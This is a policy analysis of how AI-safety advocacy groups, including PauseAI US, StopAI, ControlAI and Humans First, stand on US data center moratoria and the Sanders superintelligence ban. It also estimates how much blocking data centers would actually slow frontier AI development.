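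Dawson raised an objection from Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, who has said he would favor a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries. Elmore answered that a treaty without China would not be a global treaty, and that a treaty includes ways to check compliance, so nobody has to rely on another government's word. She mentioned two possibilities: an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a single international institution that would be the only one allowed to do the dangerous research. PauseAI US does not insist on any particular wording, since governments would have to negotiate it.

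This does not help the case for a moratorium in one country, because no treaty would bind China. Elmore made another argument in the same interview that could help, although she used it to explain why Anthropic should shut down. She said Chinese companies keep up through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. She compared them to a water-skier behind a boat, who goes fast only because the boat does and can never overtake it. If she is right, a halt that slowed the leading American companies would slow their Chinese competitors too.

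The comparison is too strong. Chinese companies also do their own large training runs and would not stop just because American companies did. They might well slow down, though, because they would have fewer new models to learn from and less reason to hurry.

A listener asked whether lawmakers had ever acted before a technology did harm. Elmore's best example was human cloning, which the world gave up even though, in her view, scientists could do it. Cloning is a reasonable precedent for stopping something early. But it is restrained mostly by national laws and a nonbinding United Nations declaration, and nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it when governments decided against it.

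### What PauseAI US asks lawmakers to do

In a call for volunteers to run local groups, PauseAI US said it wanted a global treaty against developing smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, along with federal and state safeguards on frontier AI. It also advocates government regulation of chips, according to its profile on a volunteering website. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said some other groups in Washington concentrate on domestic regulation, while his argues for international coordination. He thought one of the group's main contributions might be convincing members of Congress that an agreement is feasible, so that fewer of them believe the United States has to build human-level AI before China does.

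A data center moratorium fits poorly with that message. It would be a national measure without an international agreement, so a member of Congress who worries about China could raise the same objection that PauseAI US is trying to overcome.

But PauseAI US tells donors that it can do good even if it never gets a treaty. It expects most of its impact to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people consider politically acceptable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. An organization with that strategy can welcome a measure it hasn't campaigned for, which is roughly what Elmore did on the radio.

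The group had a good opportunity to lobby for the Sanders bill less than three weeks after its introduction. From April 11 to 14, 2026 it held its first national conference on grassroots lobbying in Washington, where volunteers would learn to lobby and then meet with their own congressional offices, according to PauseAI US's *PauseCon US*. They asked for three main things, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account:

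- a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI
- public statements from members of Congress about the risk of extinction
- support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would make developers put advanced systems through a federal testing program

The data center bill was not one of them. This is decent evidence that the bill wasn't a priority for PauseAI US that month, but not that the group disliked it. Applications had closed on February 20, more than a month before Sanders introduced the bill, so the organizers may have chosen their requests before it existed. The attendee found the meetings hard to judge, though congressional staff asked useful questions and some seemed interested.

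These meetings are central to PauseAI US's work. Elmore told WXXI that the group's focus was on "helping people make quality contacts with their representatives", and that volunteers often just want coaching. She recommended state legislators in particular, because they represent fewer people and usually pay more attention to each. Data center opponents pressure officials in much the same way, and in many states the same legislators vote on moratoria and AI safety bills.

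PauseAI US asked its New York members to call Governor Hochul and urge her to sign the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for developers of frontier models. Since June 2026, Hochul has had to decide on the legislature's data center moratorium. There is no sign that PauseAI US has made a similar request for that bill, which would count as an endorsement.

Reletter's directory listing *PauseAI US* gives the opening headings of four issues of the group's newsletter, from August 2025 to February 2026. Two are about preemption, meaning federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, one invites applications to the conference, and one promises general updates. None of the headings mentions data centers, but all four issues came out before the Sanders bill, so they don't show how the group reacted to it.

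It is also unclear whether PauseAI US took part in the July 18 protests against data centers. The organizer, Humans First, wanted to give a voice to "grassroots conservatives" in particular, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The protests took place in 42 states (Morales, *142 AI data center protests staged in 42 states*, 2026), so some PauseAI US volunteers may well have attended on their own initiative. No one appears to have spoken for PauseAI US at local hearings.

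Elmore told Goldman that her side vets volunteers carefully and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. Both would be hard at more than a hundred protests that someone else organized.

### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI had long treated PauseAI US as a separate organization. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that their appeal for funding did not concern PauseAI US. By early September 2026, PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, but said it still looked forward to working with people in the United States.

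The dispute was about how to treat people who work on AI. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, readers quoted a passage in which PauseAI wrote, "We do not attack their character." PauseAI thought such attacks violated its commitment to nonviolence, and that vilifying people the movement needed to bring into the discussion would help no one.

Elmore openly judges people. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a December 2025 interview, describes how she called one man's long, anguished explanation of why he decided to work in the industry "grade A cope". She told WXXI that idealists who join AI companies to make them safer end up believing whatever their employers need them to believe. She said she had known many of these people before their companies existed and had expected them to blow the whistle or threaten to leave.

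Several readers thought PauseAI's rule made no sense, because actions are good evidence of character and a movement has to be able to discuss whom it trusts. Others said Elmore's attacks had driven away potential allies. One reader praised her for putting more pressure on people to pick a side than anyone else who campaigns against extinction from AI. Another worried that testing whether someone opposed extinction would put off people who don't believe in that risk but would support a pause because of job losses or surveillance.

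Most opponents of data centers would be in that position, since they campaign on other grounds. But Elmore judged Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill by its expected effect on the supply of compute and did not apply such a test to them. She most harshly criticizes people who build frontier AI or defend the companies that do, and someone fighting a data center over the water supply is doing neither.

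Data centers do not seem to have contributed to the break. But because of it, Elmore's comments on the Sanders bill do not necessarily represent PauseAI's view, and PauseAI's caution about general anti-AI sentiment does not necessarily apply to PauseAI US. Elmore sounded more comfortable with that sentiment. She told Dawson that it would only keep growing, and that the first presidential candidate to make AI their issue would "cash in big".

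### StopAI's demand and its targets

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. StopAI operates from Oakland and demands a ban on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI.

StopAI members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them for it. In November 2025, while members were facing trial, someone from their defense team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as he sat onstage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The incident made national news. Reichstadter also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He had protested in similar ways for other causes, and in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

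In April 2026 Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders, told Goldman that the group was still focused on protesting at the San Francisco headquarters of frontier AI companies. StopAI is not known to have taken action at a data center or to have made a statement for or against the Sanders bill or any state moratorium.

StopAI may stay away from data centers because its members live near the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, more than a thousand miles from Abilene. Protesting at headquarters also suits its demand, because the people who decide whether to try to build superhuman AI work there, while data center staff may have no say in what the computers are training. But StopAI has not given either reason, and sitting down in front of a construction entrance would be just as consistent with its methods.

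A StopAI member who wants a ban could support a data center moratorium to slow the companies down in the meantime, or could consider it a distraction from the ban.

### The split and the question of nonviolence

In late 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another StopAI leader, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. StopAI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack came. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

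StopAI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements". The group's decision to report its own co-founder to the company it was protesting against is evidence of that commitment.

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. The 20-year-old suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. He had also joined StopAI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. StopAI said someone answered with a firm yes and he never posted there again. Both organizations condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore pointed out that the Discord server belonged to PauseAI's global organization and that PauseAI US organized its volunteers elsewhere.

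Researchers Goldman interviewed disagreed about how responsible the groups are. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of them, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, clearly distinguished people who want to destroy technology violently from groups that want regulation or a pause.

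A data center campaign would have reasons to hesitate before partnering with StopAI, whichever side is right. Residents who oppose a data center depend on the goodwill of a county board, and PauseAI's leaders had already warned that parts of the industry were trying to portray such residents as saboteurs. A partner known for arrests and a lockdown at OpenAI would make it easier to portray them that way. But there is no evidence that a data center group has turned StopAI down, or that StopAI has asked to join one.

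### The San Francisco march and Humans in Control

After the split, StopAI took part in the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. Ten days later, Elmore called a recent march the largest AI safety protest in American history, probably referring to the same one. If so, PauseAI US and StopAI both supported a legal march despite her quarrel with StopAI's founders over lawbreaking. Both founders had left StopAI by the time of the march.

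It is unclear whether the march's organizers had a position on data centers. The marchers could not have endorsed Sanders's bill, which he introduced four days later, but they could have endorsed the national moratorium that Food & Water Watch had been calling for since the previous year.

Humans in Control, a newer American group, has a similar aim to PauseAI US. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director in August. The group wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and hopes to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. It also believes that AI should help people, not replace them, and that companies and governments should be responsible for the harm AI does. It does not appear to have a position on data centers. It is a different organization from Humans First, which ran the July protests.

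## Policy-focused safety organizations

Most organizations that work on AI risk seldom hold protests and instead try to change the law through lobbying, research, lawsuits and elections. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has explicitly refused to support a ban on new data centers in the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public First Action, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI do not appear to have taken a position on a data center moratorium. But the Center for AI Safety lent money to Humans First, which later organized the July 18 data center protests.

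MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute share the pause groups' aim of preventing anyone from building the most dangerous AI. The other policy-focused organizations mostly want rules for AI companies, such as testing, transparency, liability for harm, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. A company could follow all of these rules without limiting how many data centers it builds.

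### Organizations that want to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI has studied the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI) for more than two decades, and its researchers helped found AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI now thinks that alignment work has fallen too far behind and that nobody understands current systems well enough to control them completely. "Our survival depends on delaying the creation of ASI," it writes, and it wants the delay to last as long as necessary. A data center moratorium would serve that aim only if it delayed ASI by a useful amount, and people who share the aim disagree about whether it would.

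The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. Senator Sanders quotes both documents in his data center bill and in its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Because anyone can quote a public letter, the quotations are not evidence that the institute supports the bill.

The Future of Life Institute published a national poll alongside the call to prohibit superintelligence. In the poll, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% presumably includes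 people with no opinion and people content with modest rules.

The Future of Life Institute also announced a campaign for state AI regulation, with an initial budget of six to seven figures in each state. It cited public support in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. One of its speakers was Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Maine and North Carolina have debated data center moratoria, so many of the people the campaign wanted to reach have probably heard a lot about data centers. But the state laws it sought concern safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare, which have little to do with neighbors' complaints about data center noise or water use.

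### Why ControlAI refuses to back a ban on data centers

ControlAI explained its refusal in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour probably written in the spring of 2026, since it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as recently announced. On the organization's behalf, they reject both banning new data center construction in the United States and deregulating AI so that companies can develop it faster.

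Leahy and Alfour argue that a ban on construction would not stop companies such as OpenAI and Meta from pursuing superintelligence, because new data centers are only one way to get there. If the companies could not build, they would spend the money on better algorithms and run those in the data centers they already have. As an example, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. American companies could also build in the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba would carry on regardless.

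The GPT-2 figures show how much cheaper it has become to match an old model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether companies could reach superintelligence with the hardware they have. Part of the fall in cost presumably comes from better chips. The argument about moving abroad is also weaker against the Sanders data center bill than against a simple construction ban, because the bill would prohibit exporting the chips to most countries. Leahy and Alfour do not discuss this.

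Leahy and Alfour's other argument is about national security. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and present-day models needed to build it. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, since a system that nobody can control would threaten that country's own government too. But they call a domestic ban on data centers "unilateral disarmament", because precursors also have ordinary uses in war, science and business, and a country that gave them up alone would be weaker and would be trusting its rivals to follow.

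ControlAI wants an international agreement whose obligations begin only once enough countries have joined. Members would prohibit superintelligence, monitor its precursors and verify each other's compliance. Penalties could include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size, and sanctions or tariffs on those that automate too much of their economy. ControlAI would therefore accept limits on data centers if they applied to the major powers together, but it objects to the United States going first.

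The refusal covers a national ban intended to reduce the risk from AI. Leahy and Alfour do not say whether a county should reject a project because of its water use. They also do not distinguish a permanent ban from a temporary moratorium, although a one-year halt would harm the United States much less than the disarmament they describe.

ControlAI's objections to a data center moratorium also suit an organization that has to persuade members of Congress. The Sanders data center bill has had little success with Republicans, or with Democrats who worry about losing the lead in AI to China, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Supporters of a superintelligence ban will need some of those members, and also asking them for a moratorium would probably make them harder to persuade. ControlAI does not give this as a reason, and its stated objections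 are to the policy itself.

### The same data center under a treaty and a moratorium

PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal is easier to compare with a moratorium than ControlAI's essay because it sets a numerical limit on compute, which the essay does not. Under the proposal, developers could not train a general AI system with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations unless they could guarantee its safety.

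Governor Hochul's order pauses New York State environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. A company that wants to build a 100-megawatt data center in the state might therefore have to wait up to a year, whatever it plans to run there. During the pause, Brookings notes, the state's environmental agency has to identify rules and policies that could address concerns about how data centers operate. The company could then apply again. A county moratorium would work in much the same way within the county.

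Under PauseAI's treaty, the company could build the data center immediately. Inspectors would need to check what it was training there, because a site that size could exceed the limit quickly. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100 megawatts is enough for about 67,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a training run. The whole site would perform about 2.7 × 10^19 operations a second and pass 10^25 operations in a little over four days.

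By the same calculation, a 40-megawatt data center would pass the limit in about eleven days, and New York's order does not apply to it.

| Project | New York's order | A treaty with a limit of 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New 100-megawatt site that runs existing chatbots | Permits paused for up to a year | Allowed, with inspections |
| New 100-megawatt site that stores photographs | Permits paused for up to a year | Allowed |
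| New 40-megawatt site that trains a frontier model | Not covered | Construction allowed, training prohibited unless the developer can guarantee safety |
| Existing site that trains a frontier model | Not covered, unless it needs a new permit | Training prohibited unless the developer can guarantee safety |

ControlAI's agreement could be stricter about construction, because a country might face export controls for building too much even if it trained no dangerous AI. But member countries would still care far less than local residents about where a particular data center was built.

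The moratorium has a major advantage over the treaty because it already exists. The treaty would not stop the 40-megawatt site or the 100-megawatt site until the United States and China agreed to it.

### Organizations that want rules for AI developers

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the lobbying and election group Public First Action in 2025. It wants frontier AI companies to be more transparent, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also helped found, lobbies in Washington for similar rules. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, mainly in the states.

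Export controls are especially hard to reconcile with a construction halt. Their supporters want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centers and preserve an American lead, and the United States needs its own data centers to keep that lead. An organization that wanted less computing power everywhere could consistently support both measures, but it would need a different argument from the one that usually persuades Congress.

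Public First Action also has to keep the support of both parties. It planned to support 30 to 50 candidates in 2026 and works with separate political committees for Democrats and Republicans. By October it had spent $23.3 million in primaries, more than half of it on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and lost his race. It also backed Republicans from Nebraska, Texas and Utah, and candidates this varied will not all agree about data centers.

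Opposition to data centers comes from both parties, so it is hard to say what a bipartisan group would lose by supporting a moratorium. Brookings lists Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, among politicians who have supported moratoria in their own states, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has called for a national one. But the best-known national bill comes from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress. A group with Republican allies might find it easier to defend a town's right to refuse a project than to endorse that bill.

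Donors are another possible influence. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, out of nearly $50 million the group has raised, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. Anthropic later said the group could not spend the $20 million on election advertisements. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a national moratorium on data centers would restrict its supply. There is no evidence that Anthropic's interests have affected the group's choices, and the group's focus on transparency and export controls would be easy to explain without them.

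The Alliance for Secure AI, founded in 2025 by the Republican political consultant Brendan Steinhauser, had also mainly supported regulation, including export controls and state AI laws. Its first advertising campaign used different messages for different political audiences. In November 2026 it went further and, with other AI safety nonprofits, sued several leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, under California's unfair competition law. They asked a San Francisco court to freeze new models because of the risk of catastrophe.

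A freeze on new models is close to an AI pause, though a state court would impose it. The lawsuit makes the line between organizations that want rules and those that want a halt less clear than it was at the start of the year. It also shows that an organization can move to a much stronger demand without taking up data centers. If the plaintiffs won, the companies could presumably keep building data centers but would have to stop releasing or developing models, depending on the court's order.

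### The Center for AI Safety and Humans First

The closest documented link between a safety organization and a data center campaign is between the Center for AI Safety and Humans First, which began as an attempt to organize ordinary Americans around AI safety. The center does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. In January 2026 its managing director, Oliver Zhang, and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The center supported the group during its startup and gave it a loan, which it has not yet repaid. Humans First would not disclose the amount.

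Humans First was supposed to be nonpartisan, with one coalition on the left and another on the right. When the center's staff asked who could lead the conservative coalition, Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party organizer. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Steinhauser told Transformer that he valued her ability to inspire people to act.

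The arrangement lasted a few months. Humans First launched in March, and in April it became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as chair, while the left-wing coalition began setting up on its own. Kremer said the two sides spoke differently to their supporters and that formal ties would damage trust. "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris," she said.

Criticism from technology investors and their allies seems to have hastened the split. They pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Trump listens to some of these critics and tends to distrust groups with Democratic friends. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped think up Humans First, left because he wanted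 it to stay nonpartisan.

Transformer describes the group's concentration on data centers as a later change of direction. So the loan is evidence that the Center for AI Safety wanted a popular movement for AI safety, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to stop data center construction. The center did not respond to Transformer's questions. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, speaking for himself, said that Humans First fitted the center's mission and that both could support its "focus on everyday Americans".

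Humans First does not want a national halt. It told Axios that the July protests would oppose the "unchecked expansion of AI data centers", which leaves room for some expansion. A preview version of its page on data centers, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, is more explicit: "We do not support a national data center moratorium." The group calls itself pro-innovation and defends the right of communities and states to protect themselves, demand transparency and get a fair deal. It could therefore support a local moratorium while opposing a national one, which probably suits an organization that wants to influence a president who favors the AI industry.

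The preview page also lists seven risks of AI, from mass surveillance and job loss to existential risk. It connects them to local data centers by saying that companies are training AI systems there without the community's agreement. That may not be true of a given data center, which could be running trained models or doing work unrelated to AI.

People at the protests did not necessarily share the national position. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested against a data center planned by CoreWeave. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and they wanted data center development to stop. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned about Kremer's part in January 6 only that day, from a journalist. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer's reporter seemed to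 know much about Humans First beyond the name.

This is good evidence against the claim, popular among the group's critics, that effective altruists manufactured the protests. It also suggests that the Center for AI Safety could have had little control over the result, even if it had wanted some. By the summer, an organization the center had helped create was planning a bus tour against data centers, and many of the people protesting under that organization's name had never heard of the center.

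### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders pursued the safety aim in a separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. None of its main provisions limits data center construction.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that someone could easily modify to reach human performance also counts. The first definition might already cover some existing models, depending on how a court read "broad range".

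Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as in PauseAI's treaty proposal. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

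The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop other countries from developing it.

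Sanders's data center bill halts construction but leaves AI training legal. His superintelligence bill restricts training and also covers models that a company uses only internally. However, a company could still build data centers during the training pause and have much more computing power ready when it ended.

Critics have focused on the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits, meaning abilities that could lead to superintelligence. (ControlAI uses "precursor" for chips and techniques.) According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six such traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their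 account the bill would outlaw models that companies now sell.

If Reason has read the text correctly, the bill is stricter than PauseAI's proposal in one respect, since PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal. The bill would also have one country give up useful present-day systems without waiting for the others, which ControlAI warns against. Leahy and Alfour's reasoning supports the permanent ban on superintelligence but is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill.

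Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he said such a bill should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. The full bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it, so a narrower bill would need to define more clearly what it prohibits.

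The first public supporters included employees of the companies the bill would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Scholz was speaking for himself, and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

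Food & Water Watch was an unexpected supporter of the superintelligence bill. The published passage of its June letter asking for a data center moratorium had not mentioned extinction. In September, before the sponsors had introduced the bill, the group asked supporters to tell Congress to pass it on a page titled *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The page begins with a warning that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

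The letter Food & Water Watch drafted for supporters accuses AI executives of recklessly developing a technology they cannot control and, in the same sentence, of "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers". After the bill had a number, the group paid for another appeal, *Congress*, on the liberal website Daily Kos. The environmental group was now funding a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, while ControlAI, which exists mainly to win that prohibition, would not support a national ban on new data centers.

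## Would blocking data centers slow frontier AI?

Blocking data centers in one county or state probably delays frontier AI by hours or days, because companies can build much of the rejected capacity elsewhere and keep training in the data centers they already have. A national halt of a year or more could delay it by months, and perhaps longer if companies also couldn't send the chips abroad.

### The case that it would

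Data centers for frontier AI can use as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that the research group builds from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time for a very large data center at one to three years. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four or five. (xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, which was exceptional.)

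If each generation of models needs much more compute than the last, delaying a data center can delay a model. Residents have real power over the construction schedule because developers need land-use approval and usually environmental permits. Delay is expensive even when a project goes ahead. In a detailed financial model of the industry, getting a site running quickly matters more to returns than cheap energy or tax breaks.

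Some opponents of a moratorium agree that it would slow AI. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, a commentary against the Sanders bill, Koopman and Frazier write, "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." They have an interest in making the bill sound drastic, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US assumes much the same when she calls it a possible stopgap.

Dave Karpf, who writes about how Silicon Valley sells its visions of the future, calls data center activism a "bankshot" because it would work indirectly. In his account, local fights slow the industry, investors stop believing that AI will soon transform everything, and the financial bubble bursts, leaving AI executives with less power over what happens next. On this view, it hardly matters which data centers residents block.

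AI stocks did crash in November 2026, wiping out about $3 trillion, and some people blamed the midterm elections, in which opponents of data centers did well. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the crash more to doubts about revenue that had started weeks earlier. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and make only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The crash is therefore weak evidence for Karpf's argument, though companies that find it harder to borrow will presumably also find it harder to wait out local opposition.

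### Where rejected projects go

Andy Masley is known for rebutting exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact, but he also worries about the risks of advanced AI. He thinks local opposition mostly changes where companies build. A training data center needs power and empty land, and America has a lot of both. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. His impression is that big AI companies rarely fight local opposition and instead go somewhere else. He describes this as more speculative than his usual writing.

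AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis, but still affected the same people's air and water. The institute concludes that the moratorium should be national.

A single case can't establish how often this happens, and nobody appears to have checked how many of the projects Data Center Watch counts as blocked or delayed have reappeared elsewhere. Some would probably never have opened even without opposition. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy and Klaus quote, thinks the backlash "might save them from themselves" by stopping companies from building more than they can use. Blocking those unneeded projects would barely set the industry back, though it loses some time when a blocked project has to move.

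Developers have a harder time moving data center projects elsewhere as more places refuse them. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, an August 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argued that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because projects turned away by New York would go to states like Texas. But Texas had just announced its own pause, and Smith expected serious economic damage if almost every state did the same.

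In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or opposed development (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of planned additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Both estimates are much larger than the amount anyone has stopped.

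Texas offers a good reason not to equate blocking data centers with slowing frontier AI. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up new large ones. About 300 large data centers could have faced delays, but the directive left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On September 21, he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects.

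The agency's automated filing system kept approving some of them. After two advocacy groups noticed in October, the agency suspended 17 construction approvals and switched to paper applications. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. Mesa reports that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, although the grid operator did not plan to publish its full findings until December 10.

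Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections. If she keeps that promise, her moratorium will be a much better test than New York's order of whether blocked projects relocate, because many rejected projects were expected to move to Texas.

### Training campuses and existing compute

Masley estimates that frontier training, where most dangerous abilities first appear, happens at maybe a dozen campuses. Blocking one of these would matter more than blocking an ordinary data center, but he knows of none that has been blocked. They are often far from residents who would object to them. He cites Colossus as an exception, but xAI built it in about four months, which left opponents little time to organize.

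The Texas pause may have come closest to slowing frontier AI. One of the first permits issued after it ended was for a gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts that will serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase. That is enough power for a frontier training run, though SpaceX could also use the site for inference. The freeze on environmental permits lasted about eight weeks, so it can't have delayed this one by much more than that.

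Masley also thinks opposition could make frontier training harder to monitor. Like Elmore, he thinks gigantic campuses help with monitoring because they are easy to find, and pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings would reduce that advantage. New York's 50-megawatt threshold gives companies a reason to build just below it.

A moratorium on new data centers also leaves existing ones running. Brookings adds that state and local moratoria will not slow projects already under way, although the Sanders bill would stop those too. In March, shortly before Sanders introduced the bill, a critic who shares his fear of losing control of superintelligent AI objected to his plan. The critic expected companies to spend the moratorium doing better research with the compute they had and preparing power supplies for when construction resumed. The critic thought that even a year's freeze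 might delay frontier capabilities by only months, and that AI companies and their investors would lobby hard to end it sooner.

The length of any delay depends partly on what companies do when compute is scarce. Most AI chips can handle both training and inference, so a company could keep its training runs going by serving fewer users. Masley thinks restrictions make AI slower, more expensive and less available to the public while the training he worries about continues mostly as before.

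MacCarthy and Klaus expect the reverse. They say OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on training because each fears the other will gain a decisive lead. If nobody can get enough compute to pull ahead, that fear weakens, and companies can move their chips to inference, which brings in the revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses.

Companies short of computing power could plausibly cut either training or service to customers, and the choice probably depends on why they are training. A company under pressure from its investors would favor paying customers, while one that believes it is close to superintelligence would favor training. Several leading companies talk as if they believe they are that close. A ban in a single state would hardly force any company to choose.

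### Narayanan's estimate and a rough calculation

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, says it is based on the assumption that companies would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. He considers this unrealistic, so by his reasoning the estimate is too high.

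The estimated effect of a ban in one state also depends on the state. Virginia and Texas have far more data centers than most other states. In a state with a frontier training campus, a ban that stopped the campus from expanding could set back one leading company by months, even if the industry's total compute barely changed.

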